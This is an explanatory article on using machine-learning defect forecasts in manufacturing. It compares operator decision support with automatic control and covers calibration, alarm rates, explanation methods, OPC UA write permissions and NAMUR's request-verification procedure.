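# Operator decision support versus automatic control for machine-learning quality predictions in manufacturing

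## Quality prediction in factories and who acts on it

Quality prediction in manufacturing uses production data to estimate whether a part or batch will be defective. Manufacturers train a statistical model on past production, then give it current sensor readings and machine settings to estimate the risk of a defect, usually as a probability. An advisory system shows this risk to the machine's operator, who decides what to do. In closed-loop control, software uses the risk to change the machine's settings automatically. Much of the disagreement about these systems is over whether having an operator review the predictions improves decisions about quality or only delays them.

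### Why defects are hard to prevent

A factory chooses its settings, or setpoints, such as temperature, pressure and speed. It has much less control over the other influences on the product, which engineers call disturbances. In injection moulding, for example, a machine melts plastic granules and forces the melt into a steel mould. One delivery of granules flows more easily than the next, damp granules leave streaks on the surface, the hall warms up in the afternoon, and the mould wears. As a result, identical settings can produce good parts one day and warped parts the next.

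Factories also tend to discover defects late. Some faults are visible as soon as the mould opens, but warping develops while the part cools, other faults appear only in a laboratory test, and a few are found when a customer tries to fit the part days later. In the meantime the machine has kept running under the same conditions, and anyone looking for the cause has to reconstruct them.

Suppose a moulding line makes 240 parts an hour, 2% of them are defective, and each defect costs the company 20 euros. The line then produces an average of 4.8 defective parts an hour, at a cost of 96 euros an hour, or 768 euros over an eight-hour shift. At that defect rate, preventing defects could save at most 96 euros an hour, however good the model is and whoever acts on its predictions. If the laboratory takes four hours to return a result, the line makes another 960 parts in the meantime.

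The traditional tool for catching trouble earlier is the control chart, which the American physicist Walter Shewhart devised in the 1920s for the manufacture of telephone equipment. An inspector measures a few parts at regular intervals, for example weighing five every half hour, and plots the average. The chart has a centre line at the long-run average and a limit on either side. The limits are usually three standard deviations from the centre line, based on how much the plotted averages varied while the process ran steadily. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a cause. If the averages follow a normal distribution, about one in 370 falls outside by chance, so a steady process checked every half hour round the clock gives a false alarm roughly every eight days.

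The limits are just as useful for telling an operator when to leave the machine alone. If the operator corrects the machine after every part by that part's full deviation, the next part carries its own random error minus the previous part's. When the errors are independent, this doubles the variance. Software that adjusts a machine can make the same mistake much faster.

A predictive model might fix two weaknesses of control charts. The charts require a part to have been measured already, and an ordinary chart tracks only one quantity at a time, so it can miss a harmful combination of small shifts in temperature, pressure and moisture.

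### What a defect model does

A defect model is a model trained on past production data to estimate the chance that a part or batch will be defective. The usual method is supervised learning. Ördek, Borgianni and Coatanea (2024), in *Machine learning-supported manufacturing*, distinguish it from other methods by its training data, which contain the wanted output as well as the inputs. For the moulding line, the training data would be a table with one row per part. Most columns hold inputs, such as the barrel temperature, injection pressure, time the mould stayed closed, humidity in the hall and delivery the granules came from. The last column holds the inspector's verdict, good or defective. A training program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs closely fit the recorded verdicts. Engineers then test the model on later production data that were not used in training.

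The simplest version is logistic regression. The software multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the products and a constant into a score *s*, and converts the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of −3.9 gives a probability of about 2%, which is the moulding line's average, and a score of −1.4 gives about 20%. More complex models, such as neural networks or large sets of decision trees, can also capture effects that depend on each other, such as when high pressure does harm only if the melt is cool.

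The model outputs a forecast of the risk that a part will be defective. This forecast can be checked against how often defects occur. If the model is well calibrated, about one in five of the parts with a 20% forecast turn out defective. The forecast does not include a remedy, so the operator's experience, a written rule or a second model has to determine what to do about a part at risk, such as raising the barrel temperature by five degrees.

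Building the training table is often harder than training the model. Each inspection result has to be matched with the readings for the same part, which is easy if every part carries a serial number but difficult if parts drop into a shared bin. Defects are also scarce in a well-run factory. Running round the clock, the hypothetical line makes 5,760 parts a day, of which only about 115 are defective, and these include several kinds of fault with different causes.

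Success in one plant is also weak evidence of success in another. Ördek and colleagues reviewed 114 journal articles on machine learning in manufacturing and deliberately did not compare the models' performance. Articles use different measures, some report none, and the context of use matters so much that they thought a comparison could mislead. The same caution applies to published accuracy figures for defect models.

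### The software around the machine

Factory software is layered on top of the sensors, which measure temperatures, pressures and positions, and the heaters, valves and motors that do the physical work. The first layer is the machine controller, a rugged computer that runs a fixed program many times a second to read the sensors, compare the readings with the settings, and adjust the heaters and valves. The operator's screen displays readings and alarms and lets the operator enter new settings. A data archive, called a historian, stores the readings with their times. The production-management system, usually called a manufacturing execution system (MES), tracks orders and batches, including which delivery of material went into which batch, and often holds the inspection results.

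A defect model takes its inputs from the archive and, in many plants, its quality results from the production-management system. It commonly runs on a separate computer and only has to read from these systems to make a forecast. To change a setting, it also needs write access, which is permission to alter values in the control system.

The machine controller already works in a closed loop. When the barrel temperature falls below its setting of 230 °C, the controller turns up the heater, and nobody suggests that an operator should approve this first. The dispute is about who or what should decide to change the setting itself, for example from 230 °C to 235 °C.

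### How much authority a model can have

Several arrangements lie between a forecast that nobody sees and a model that runs the process unattended. The table orders them by how much authority the model has, from least to most, using the example of the moulding line when the forecast risk rises.

| Authority | What happens when the risk rises | Position of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | The software stores the forecast and shows it to nobody on the shift | Runs the machine without the forecast |
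| Warn | The screen shows an alert; the operator works out what to do, if anything | In the loop |
| Recommend | The screen also proposes a change, such as a barrel 5 °C hotter; the operator enters it or does not | In the loop |
| Act after approval | The software prepares the change and makes it once the operator confirms | In the loop |
| Act unless stopped | The software makes the change while the operator watches and can stop it | On the loop |
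| Act alone | The software makes the change with nobody watching | Outside the loop |

Recording only is mostly a way to test the model. Engineers run it on live data without using its output, and later compare its forecasts with what the inspectors found. They call this shadow running. Warning requires an alert threshold, which is the forecast risk above which the software alerts the operator. The threshold determines how many false alarms the operator has to deal with. The software needs write access for "act after approval" and every option below it, even though a person still makes every decision under "act after approval".

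A human is *in the loop* when no change takes effect until a person approves or makes it. A human is *on the loop* when the software acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *On the Loop* (Fagan, 2022), a column in the trade magazine *Gear Technology*, also separates the two by whether a person must approve changes in advance. But it traces "in the loop" to an older engineering requirement for a human "who could halt systems", and by the table above that person could be only on the loop. Because the phrase can cover both arrangements, its use in a brochure or policy doesn't reliably show whether a change has to wait for a person.

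Fagan expects faster automation to move more people from in the loop to on the loop, but doubts that they can do much there, because the volume and pace of information may leave them no time to intervene. Fagan is a trade columnist and offers no measurements from a factory. The argument is also weaker for a process that drifts over hours than for one that goes wrong in seconds.

A factory can use different rows of the table for different adjustments. The same model might adjust the barrel temperature automatically within two degrees of the approved value, need approval to go further, and only recommend changes to injection pressure. People arguing about "automatic control" can easily misunderstand each other when one side means the two-degree correction and the other means control of the whole machine.

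### Predicting a defect and inspecting a finished part

An inspection model classifies a part that already exists, typically from a camera image, whereas a defect model in the strict sense estimates the risk of a defect before it occurs, while it might still be prevented. In their review, Ördek and colleagues similarly separate "production monitoring", which takes place during manufacture, from "quality control operations", which check the finished part against its design.

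Inspection and the tuning of process settings also face different practical obstacles. *AI in manufacturing*, an OECD chapter on the European Union, lists the obstacles for inspection as the need for large labelled datasets, changing light, and high rates of false positives and negatives, which are mostly problems of recognition. For tuning process settings, such as controlling injection pressure to reduce rejects, it lists the high cost of failed experiments, slow feedback and resistance from operators. A wrong adjustment can spoil the parts that follow, while a wrong classification in inspection scraps a good part or lets a bad one through.

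Many systems fall between inspection and forecasting. For example, software can estimate a moulded part's quality from the readings of the cycle that made it, before anyone measures the part. The estimate works like an inspection of that part, because changing the machine's settings can no longer improve the part, but it also works like a forecast for the next one if conditions stay the same.

Human review is much harder when a model forecasts the quality of the next part than when it judges a part already made. An inspector who doubts the model's verdict can examine the part, but an operator who doubts a forecast must rely on indirect signs because the part doesn't exist yet. Some of these signs may be good ones. For example, the operator may know that a colleague has just opened a new delivery of granules, which the training data doesn't record. The operator also gets worse feedback. If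 they raise the temperature after a warning and the next parts are good, they can't tell from the parts alone whether the change prevented defects or the warning was a false alarm.

Much of the experimental evidence on how people work with quality models comes from inspection, where an experimenter can know the right answer for every part. This evidence is relevant to forecasting but does not transfer to it directly.

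### How common machine learning is in factories

Survey figures on adoption differ widely. The OECD, citing official European Union statistics, reports that 2.7% of manufacturers with ten or more employees used machine learning for data analysis in 2024. In the *Survey* (2026) by the Manufacturing Leadership Council, an American industry body, 66% of respondents used machine learning, but the write-up gives no sample size or evidence that the respondents were typical. Company size explains some of the difference. Fraunhofer ISI's *Artificial Intelligence in Production*, based on a representative German survey of about 1,600 manufacturers, reports that 13% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI in production, compared with about 30% of those with at least 500.

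These figures also don't show how much control the models have over production. One category in the European statistics combines software that automates workflows with software that assists in decision making, so it doesn't separate automatic control from decision support.

The best recent figure for AI use in larger manufacturing firms comes from Bitkom's *Industrie 4.0* (2026), a representative telephone survey by the German digital industry association. It covered 555 German manufacturers with at least 100 employees in February and March 2026, with a margin of error of four percentage points. Forty per cent said they already used AI in production, and another 38% were planning to. The question covered AI in general, so the share using machine learning to predict defects is probably much lower.

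## Turning a defect model into a warning an operator can use

Before a defect model's forecast can serve as a warning, engineers have to check that the training records are accurate and that defects occur about 20% of the time when the model predicts a 20% risk. They also have to decide what level of risk justifies interrupting the operator, and check that the warning will leave the operator enough time to act.

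### Matching the readings to the part

Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects*, struggled to match inspection results with machine readings at a foundry that casts powertrain components for heavy vehicles. The foundry pours molten metal around cores, sand-and-resin shapes that leave hollows inside the casting. The quality records listed defects by casting, but the core-making machines logged their readings by core. The production-management system did not explicitly link cores to castings at its lower levels, so the researchers needed several attempts to trace defects back to the cores. Their records covered 571,673 products.

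Engineers can also match records by time. Greif, Ortner and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cost-Optimal Zero-Defect Manufacturing in Injection Molding*, studied a machine that moulds carbon-fibre-reinforced shells for cars in a cycle of about 20 seconds. They merged the machine's log with external sensor data and discarded the first 210 records because the timestamps did not match. With a cycle this short, a clock error of 20 seconds assigns every reading to the wrong part.

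Each reading must also be available when the model makes its forecast. Greif and colleagues filled gaps in the sensor data by interpolating between the previous and next cycles. They argued that conditions in the machine change too slowly for this to reveal which parts were defective. This approach is reasonable for a study of old records, but a live system has no reading from the next cycle and needs another way to fill the gap.

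### How inspectors' mistakes limit the model

The quality labels in the training table may be wrong. David Blondheim examined this problem in his doctoral thesis, *System Understanding of High Pressure Die Casting Process and Data* (2021), which he wrote while working for Mercury Marine, an American maker of boat engines with its own die-casting foundry. Die casting resembles injection moulding but uses molten metal, and a common defect is porosity, or small holes inside the metal. The thesis describes several ways in which castings get misleading labels.

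Inspectors record only "acceptable" or "scrap". Under a 2 mm limit, a casting with a 2.1 mm hole is scrap and one with a 1.9 mm hole is acceptable, although the two are almost the same. The holes also form partly at random. In one experiment, a foundry made 100 castings without changing the process and X-rayed them. Consecutive castings had quite different holes, and the critical process readings for the best nine castings did not differ statistically from those for the worst nine. Machining then affects whether anyone sees a hole, because a drill may open it or pass just beside it.

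Inspectors also miss visible defects. In *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification*, Blondheim cites research in which people who inspected every machined part found 50% to 80% of the defective ones. He expects most factories to be near 50%, because few train their inspectors thoroughly.

The training table contains castings with the same readings but opposite inspection results, and no model can separate them from those readings. If the cause is randomness in the metal, better inspection will not help, but measuring another process variable might.

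Missed defects make a model's false alarm count look too high and its risk forecasts too low. Suppose the inspectors on the moulding line find only half of the 4.8 defective parts it makes each hour. Even a perfect model would then appear to give 2.4 false alarms an hour, because the records list the missed parts as good. A model trained on these records would forecast a risk of about 10% for parts whose true risk is 20%. If the inspectors miss defects at random, the model can still rank the parts correctly, and engineers can rescale its forecasts after re-inspecting a sample more carefully. But the model will also miss any kind of fault that the inspectors consistently overlook.

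Old labels can also become useless when a customer tightens the limit on hole size, because nobody can regrade past castings that were recorded only as "acceptable". Recording the size of the hole would avoid this.

Blondheim, in *Impact on Supervised Machine Learning*, treats the share of wrong labels as the lowest error rate the model can reach. He compares the model's error rate with a "critical error threshold", above which the model saves no money. The threshold depends on the costs of scrap, further work on parts that turn out to be bad, and installing the model.

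Factories are a demanding setting for predictive models because most already make few defects. If 5% of castings are scrap, assuming every casting is good gives an error rate of only 5%, and a model has to improve on that by enough to pay for itself. Blondheim contrasts this with online advertising, where a model that raises the share of people who click from 2% to 5% is a success despite an error rate of 95%.

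A single error rate can be misleading, though, when one kind of error costs more than another. On the moulding line, assuming that every part is good gives an error rate of 2%. A model that catches 80% of defects and flags 5% of good parts has an error rate of 5.3%, yet it can save money if a missed defect costs much more than a false alarm. Blondheim acknowledges that it may be worth tuning a model towards one kind of error.

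He concludes that until factories improve their labels and measurements, success with supervised learning will be limited to "highly controlled research or academic experiments". This is probably too pessimistic for manufacturing as a whole, since hidden holes in die castings are a hard case. In the injection-moulding study, the best approach missed an average of only two of the 39 defective parts in the test data, although it was tested on stored records, not in live production. The foundry study fits his view better. Rajasekaran and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of good and defective cores, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The models were right 41% to 74% of the time, depending on the machine and the kind of defect.

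### Training on rare defects

A model that labels every part on the moulding line as good is right 98% of the time but finds no defects. To prevent this, engineers often rebalance the training data. Rajasekaran and colleagues discarded good cores until they had equal numbers of good and defective ones. Greif and colleagues used SMOTE, a method that creates artificial defective parts with readings between those of real ones.

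Ben Brahem (2025), in *Amélioration du contrôle qualité par des méthodes d'apprentissage automatique*, built a defect model for a tyre plant in Quebec, where fewer than 5% of the records showed the adhesion defect of interest. The method removes records that blur the boundary between good and defective tyres, and generates artificial records with a neural network. The model had an F1-score of 84%. This score combines the share of defects caught with the share of alerts that are correct, so it can't be used to work out how many false alarms an operator would get. An F1-score of 84% could mean that the model catches 84% of defects and 84% of its alerts are correct, or that it catches 95% of defects and only 75% of its alerts are correct.

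Dividing defects into kinds worsens the shortage of examples. *Multiclass Defect Classification from Legacy Foundry Data* (2026) covers 51,377 products and 193 defect categories, an average of 266 products per category.

Rebalancing the training data helps a model find defects but distorts its probabilities. If a line has 2% defects, training on equal numbers of good and defective parts multiplies the odds of a defect by 49. A part with a true risk of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, then gets odds of 49 to 4, which the screen would show as a risk of 92%. An operator would expect nearly all such warnings to be right, when four out of five would be false alarms. Dividing the model's odds by 49 corrects this in theory, but engineers still need to compare the corrected forecasts with real outcomes.

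### Making 20% mean 20%

To calibrate a model, engineers take parts that they did not use in training, with the normal mix of good and defective ones, and fit a curve that converts the model's scores into observed defect rates. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve. It keeps the formula for logistic regression but adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, to stretch and shift the score *s*:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a·s + b)))

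Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can follow more shapes than Platt scaling, but it needs more data and can fit steps to chance variation.

One measure of the result is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a defective part as 1 and a good part as 0. A 20% forecast of a defect scores 0.64 if the part is defective and 0.04 if it is good, and lower averages are better. In tests on images of products and processes, *Beyond CLIP* (2026) found that calibration improved the Brier score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and application. Isotonic regression usually brought forecasts closer to observed frequencies than Platt scaling did, but it was not better on every measure.

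Checking calibration takes a long time when defects are rare. Among 100 parts with a 20% forecast, the expected number of defects is 20, but chance alone typically moves the actual count by about four in either direction. Good calibration is also not enough to make a model useful. A forecast of 2% for every part on the moulding line would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never single out a part for attention.

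### How many alerts are right

Suppose that, at some alert threshold, the model on the moulding line catches 80% of defective parts and flags 5% of good ones. Each hour, it flags an average of 3.84 of the 4.8 defective parts and 11.76 of the 235.2 good parts, or 6.5% of all parts. The operator gets about 16 alerts an hour, roughly one every four minutes, and about three-quarters of them are false alarms.

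The main reason is that defects are rare. The share of alerts that are right is

r·d / (r·d + f·(1 − d))

where *d* is the share of parts that are defective, *r* the share of defective parts flagged and *f* the share of good parts flagged. If 22% of parts were defective, the same model would be right in 82% of its alerts. With 2% defective, it could only be right half the time if it flagged 1.6% of good parts instead of 5%.

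The process industries, such as refining and chemicals, have published guidelines on how many alarms an operator can handle. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, three of these guidelines (EEMUA 191, ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682) set the maximum at a long-term average of 12 new alarms an hour. An article from Emerson, a maker of control systems, says that under ISA-18.2 one alarm every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable. In the article's example of a poorly performing control room, operators acknowledged eight alarms in 20 minutes and acted on two.

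These limits are only a rough guide for a moulding hall, where the work is different. But they cover alarms from all sources, and the defect model alone would raise more than 12 an hour on a single machine. An operator in charge of four such machines would get about 62 alarms an hour.

Lowering the threshold catches more defects but also causes more false alarms. In the test data of Greif and colleagues, with 39 defective and 1,144 good parts, the plain model missed about three defects and gave 24 false alarms on average. With SMOTE and a very low threshold, it missed two and gave 86, so about 30% of its alerts were correct. This is roughly 50 extra false alarms for each extra defect caught. The number of false alarms also varied widely when the researchers retrained the model with different random starting points, with a standard deviation of 152.

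The researchers still preferred the low threshold because they assumed that a missed defect costs 100 euros and a false alarm only 50 cents, to recheck the part. On these assumptions, average costs fell by about a third, from 334 to 227 euros. In the abstract, they report a saving of over 75%, which does not follow from these figures.

### When an alert is worth acting on

The right threshold for the risk that a part will be defective (*p*) depends on the cost of acting (*C*), the loss if the part is defective (*L*) and the share of defects that the action prevents (*e*).

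If the operator does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If the operator acts, the factory pays C and still suffers the defects that the action fails to prevent, so the expected cost is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is cheaper when

C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

p > C / (e × L)

If acting costs 2 euros, a defect costs 20 euros and the action prevents half of the defects, the warning threshold is a defect probability of 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%. If the action prevented only a tenth of defects, the threshold would be 100%, and no warning would justify acting.

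The formula also shows that the margin can be narrow. If the operator acts on all 15.6 alerts an hour, the actions cost 31 euros and prevent defects that would have cost 38 euros. The gain is about 7 euros an hour, before the cost of the model, on a line where defects cost 96 euros an hour. If the action prevented less than about 41% of the correctly predicted defects, responding to every alert would lose money.

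The hardest number to obtain is *e*, because production records rarely show what would have happened without the action. Engineers may have to estimate it in a trial. The cost of acting includes the operator's time and any good parts that the change of settings can spoil. But one change may also protect several parts. If it protects four in a row, each with the same risk, the potential loss is four times as large and the threshold falls from 20% to 5%.

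*A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) gives a similar rule for approving a whole production process. Under this rule, a manufacturer would reject the process when the risk that it is inadequate exceeds C / (L + C), where C is the cost of rejecting an adequate process and L is the cost of approving an inadequate one. The formula differs because C arises only if the rejection is a mistake, whereas acting on an alert has a cost whether or not the alert is correct.

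Both rules need calibrated probabilities. The best threshold Greif and colleagues found was 0.02, the lowest they tried above zero, but it did not correspond to a 2% risk because SMOTE had changed the scale of the predicted probabilities. A factory that applied the same threshold to a calibrated model would be using a different rule.

Jiang and Yang also show that a fixed cut-off gives unstable decisions near the limit. In their setting, a process whose true quality is exactly at the limit passes about half the time, depending on which parts are sampled. Similarly, a risk forecast that hovers around 20% would switch an alert on and off. Acting and not acting cost almost the same near that risk, so little money depends on any one decision, but the repeated switching would be a nuisance. Software can reduce it by starting the alert at 20% and ending it only when the risk falls below, say, 15%.

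### Reducing the number of alerts

If the same temperature drift affects a run of parts, the operator needs one alert rather than one per part. Showing at most one alert every ten minutes would limit the moulding line to six an hour, but it could hide a second, unrelated problem that arises within the ten minutes. Grouping alerts by likely cause reduces this risk, but only if the software identifies the causes correctly.

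The software can also hold its warning until two parts in a row exceed the threshold. If false alarms were independent, this would cut them from 11.8 to about 0.6 an hour. The real reduction would be smaller because damp granules or a warm hall affect several consecutive parts, so false alarms tend to come in runs.

Waiting for a second part takes only 15 seconds on this line, but it would cut the chance of an alert for an isolated defective part from 80% to about 4%, because the good part before it would also have to exceed the threshold. In a long run of defective parts, the chance of an alert by the second part would be 64%, and it would rise as the run continued.

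Whether to wait therefore depends on how defects arise. Waiting works when a process drifts, but it would not work for the porosity in Blondheim's castings, which varied from one casting to the next even though the process did not change.

### Leaving enough time to act

A forecast has to arrive while someone can still prevent the defect. Greif and colleagues report that their model makes a forecast in milliseconds, which is negligible in a 20-second cycle. But the operator also needs time to notice the alert and decide what to do, and the machine needs time to respond. If a barrel takes four minutes to settle at a new temperature, the moulding line makes another 16 parts in the meantime. A forecast for only the next part therefore can't help the operator decide on the barrel temperature. Either the model has to forecast the risk several minutes ahead, or the operator has to choose a faster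 action, such as setting the next few parts aside for inspection.

The order of production steps can give operators time to act on a warning. In the foundry that Rajasekaran and colleagues studied, workers and machines coat, heat, inspect and assemble the cores before anyone pours the metal, so someone warned about a core could remove it before it ruins a casting. The team recommends building such warnings into the production-management system but did not deploy them in its study.

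### What the operator should see

A useful alert shows the risk, how uncertain the estimate is, which measurements contributed to it and what the operator could do. For the moulding line, it might look like this:

| Item | Example | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 24%: about one in four parts like this was defective | The calibrated model |
| Uncertainty | Probably between 13% and 35%, based on 60 similar parts | The amount of comparable data |
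| Contributing measurements | Moisture and injection pressure, both above their usual range | An explanation method and the normal ranges |
| Suggested action | Check the granule dryer | A rule written by process engineers |

A 24% defect forecast based on 60 similar parts describes the same risk as one based on thousands, but it could easily change as more data come in. Showing this uncertainty would be particularly important after a change of mould or material, when the model has few comparable parts.

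Belmouadden, Dadouchi and Pellerin (2025), in *Real-time decision support system for dynamic optimization in multi-product process manufacturing*, designed a screen of this kind at Polytechnique Montréal. They used data on about 3.5 million tyres of 500 types that a manufacturer assembled in 2023. In 22% of cases, the lengths of the joints between layers were outside the permitted range. Operators corrected these tyres, so few became quality problems, but the corrections caused frequent short stoppages.

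The model caught 62% of the tyres with this problem according to the abstract and 66% according to the conclusion. Neither figure is enough to judge the system without knowing how many false alarms it raised, since flagging 62% of tyres at random would also catch about 62% of the problem tyres. The share of correct alerts differed between groups of machines and tended to be higher where problem tyres were more common. The researchers call for more reliable predictions.

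Their proposed screen warns about the tyre in production, forecasts the next three and suggests whether to raise or lower the pressure or the length of a layer. The operator can make and confirm a change, acknowledge the alert without acting, or skip the suggestion. The system cannot recommend the size of the change, so the researchers call it only "partially actionable". They tested the model on past records and did not measure how operators would use the screen.

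The strongest predictors included what had happened to the previous tyres, which supports the idea that problems in this plant come in runs. To explain individual forecasts, the researchers used LIME, a method that slightly alters the inputs for one tyre, observes how the forecast changes and fits a simple model to the results. The operator could not adjust some of the contributing factors, such as an unusually long cycle time. If a screen lists these factors without marking them as non-adjustable, the operator could look for a setting that doesn't exist.

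### How SHAP values divide up a forecast

Greif and colleagues used SHAP, another common explanation method, which divides the difference between a forecast and the average forecast among the inputs. The division follows a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players.

Suppose the average risk is 2% and a particular part has a forecast of 20%. There are two inputs, temperature and moisture. If the calculation takes into account only this part's temperature, the forecast is 6%, and if it takes into account only the moisture, the forecast is 4%. The contribution of each input depends on which comes first:

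| Order | Temperature adds | Moisture adds |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, then moisture | 4 points | 14 points |
| Moisture, then temperature | 16 points | 2 points |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 10 points | 8 points |

The two SHAP values add up to 18 percentage points, the difference between 2% and 20%. With more inputs, the method averages over all possible orders in the same way. Software uses shortcuts because even ten inputs have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

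SHAP values describe how the model arrived at its forecast, which may be wrong. They don't show how uncertain the forecast is. They also don't show what would happen if the operator changed a setting, because a measurement that contributes to the forecast may be a symptom of the problem and not its cause. When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, such as motor power and total power, SHAP can split the contribution among them and make each look less important.

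Two models of the same process can even produce opposite explanations. Greif and colleagues found that higher heating power made one of their models more likely to predict a defective part and another more likely to predict a good one, although both predicted well. Their SHAP results show that motor power and nozzle temperature influenced the models' predictions, and it is reassuring that engineers find this plausible. Greif and colleagues argue that the results confirm that the models rely on physically relevant measurements and not on spurious correlations, but a physically relevant measurement can still have a spurious correlation with defects, which SHAP cannot detect.

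### Which explanations different staff want

For *Explainability Requirements for Industry 5.0*, Mević and Krivić interviewed four engineers at the chipmaker Infineon about what they would need from software that predicts product quality from process data. Two were process engineers, who keep daily production running, and two were development engineers, who design new processes.

The process engineers mainly wanted to know what was wrong and where to look. They wanted to see which inputs the software used, whether these were within their limits, and whether the software had accounted for recent maintenance or a change of product. They had little interest in how the model worked. The development engineers wanted a basic understanding of the algorithm, confidence scores, a sign of whether the model had enough data, and a way to see how changing a setting would affect the result.

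None of the four participants asked for scores showing how much each input contributed, which is what SHAP provides. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because people rarely ask for a technique they haven't used, and AI had little role in the participants' daily work. Four interviews of about 15 minutes each at one company can suggest what to test, but they can't establish what most engineers want. The study also included no machine operators. Their needs may be closer to those of the process engineers, but they may have less freedom to investigate a fault. Interviews about preferences also can't show whether explanations help people make better decisions.

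## Connecting forecasts to factory control software

A defect model usually runs on a different computer from the machine controller, so factory software has to carry readings to the model and forecasts to the operator's screen. The same connections can carry new settings back to the machine if the factory allows it.

### From the sensor to the screen and back

Engineers can run the model on a computer beside the machine, on a server in the plant or in a remote data centre. A computer beside the machine keeps working when the network fails, while a central one is easier to maintain and can serve many machines. Sending the data elsewhere doesn't have to take long. Saeidi Aminabadi, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Industry 4.0 In-Line AI Quality Control of Plastic Injection Molded Parts*, built an automatic moulding cell that passed its measurements through a cloud storage service. The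 cell still measured each part, analysed the data and chose new settings within one production cycle.

Suppose damp granules raise the forecast risk on the moulding line to 24%. Sensors measure the moisture of the granules and the pressure in the mould, and a collecting program copies the timestamped readings to the data archive. At the end of each cycle, another program fetches the readings, reduces them to the model's input values, such as the peak pressure, and checks that none is missing. The model calculates the risk, and the program stores the forecast and sends it to the screen. Because 24% is above the 20% alert threshold, the screen shows an alert with a suggestion to check the granule dryer.

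The operator finds the dryer running at 70 °C instead of the usual 80 °C and enters the higher value on its control panel. The dryer's controller turns up the heater, and the archive records the new setting. The operator then marks the alert as "acted on" and gives the reason.

That last step matters because the archive records that someone changed the dryer's temperature but not why. A useful log links the forecast, the model version, the operator's response, the old and new settings and the inspection results. Without these links, engineers can't estimate what share of defects the operators' actions prevent, which they need to set the alert threshold. Missing links could also make the next version of the model less accurate. If an operator's action prevents a defect, the training table may pair a high moisture reading with a good part, and the new model would learn that damp granules are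 less harmful than they are.

In *0-DMF*, Coutinho, Pereira and Gonçalves describe software they built for a Portuguese maker of melamine-coated wood panels. The application receives readings from the production line through MQTT, a simple messaging protocol. It cleans the data, calculates the risk of a defect, stores both in a database and suggests new settings to the operator. Specialists at the plant identified ten settings that operators could change quickly enough, and the researchers aimed to produce each suggestion within two minutes.

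In their tests, the suggested settings reduced the model's average forecast of defect probability by 28 percentage points, which is not a measured fall in defects. The software explains a forecast only when the risk is above 50%, so a factory with an alert threshold of 20% would give its operators some warnings without an explanation.

### Reading and writing through OPC UA

Machines from different makers need a common way to exchange data. One widely used standard is OPC UA (Open Platform Communications Unified Architecture). The OPC Foundation, an industry body, first released it in 2008, and it became the international standard IEC 62541 in 2011, according to the foundation's *What is OPC UA?*. A program on the machine, called a server, offers a list of variables, such as the barrel temperature and its setting. Other programs, called clients, can browse the list, read current and past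 values, subscribe to notifications and, with permission, write new values. For injection moulding, a further standard, EUROMAP 83, defines which information the machines exchange and in what form.

The technical difference between an advisory system and a controller is write access. The OPC Foundation's *8.57 AccessLevelType*, part of the OPC UA specification, defines seven yes-or-no flags for each variable, including separate flags for reading the current value (worth 1), writing it (worth 2) and reading its history (worth 4). A program that can read the barrel setting and its history has an access level of 1 + 4 = 5, and adding write access raises it to 7.

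The OPC Foundation's *9.3 Variable specific Node Attributes* also specifies an access level for each variable that depends on the user. The operator's account can have write access to the barrel setting while the model's account can only read it. The controller that Saeidi Aminabadi and colleagues built writes the injection speed and holding pressure to the machine's OPC UA server. Without write access, it could only recommend these settings.

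Blocking writes to variables is not quite enough to make a system advisory. The OPC Foundation also lists "method execution" among the uses of OPC UA, so a client can ask the server to run a procedure. If a procedure changes a setting, engineers also have to block the model's account from running it.

Some software changes a setting after the operator confirms the change. If the program that asks for confirmation also has write access, a bug could send the change without approval. It is safer for the model's program to only submit a proposal and for the control system to make the change under the operator's account, because the model's program then can't bypass the operator's approval.

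Engineers can also restrict which data an AI system can read. IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?*, an article sponsored by the software company HighByte, describes a system at the drug maker Bayer in which an AI agent can request only certain data from the plant's archive.

### NAMUR's separate channel

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in chemicals and other process industries, designed the NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA) to let outside software read plant data through a second communication channel. NAMUR says this has "no impact on the automation system". A company can therefore add monitoring software to an existing plant without rebuilding its controls. NAMUR published the basic concept as recommendation NE 175 in July 2020.

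NOA separates core process control from two areas for monitoring and optimisation, one for the individual plant and one that can cover several sites. A defect model would run in one of the monitoring areas. NAMUR's NE 177 specifies a security gateway between monitoring and control. Process Technology Online's *Security solutions for the process industry* explains that the gateway prevents the monitoring side from affecting the process.

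The second channel can also carry data from extra sensors. NAMUR's *NE 183 is newly published* (2022) says that these sensors do not control critical or safety-relevant tasks. A company that wants to turn an advisory model into a controller should therefore check whether the model depends on such sensors.

Some useful forecasts do call for a change in the plant, and NAMUR covers this in NE 178, which it published in March 2025. Outside software sends a request instead of writing directly to the controller. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, worked from a description of the draft and demonstrated the procedure on a water tank. The request has to pass these checks in order:

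1. **Authentication and authorisation:** The server checks who sent the request and whether that sender has permission.
2. **Verification:** It tests the request against rules that the plant owner has written.
3. **Mapping:** The software translates a general request, such as stopping the flow of water into the tank, into a specific change, such as closing valve 0041.
4. **Acceptance:** It checks whether the plant is ready for the change, including whether any staff who need to be there are present.
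5. **Mapping verification:** It checks whether the specific change still makes sense. If a request contains several changes and one is impossible, the software rejects them all.

In the demonstration, outside software could only send requests to open or close the inlet valve. The receiving software rejected requests to close the valve if the water level was below the midpoint between its minimum and maximum. It also recorded every request with the time. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* adds that the sender receives the outcome of a request but no information about the internal workings of the plant's control system.

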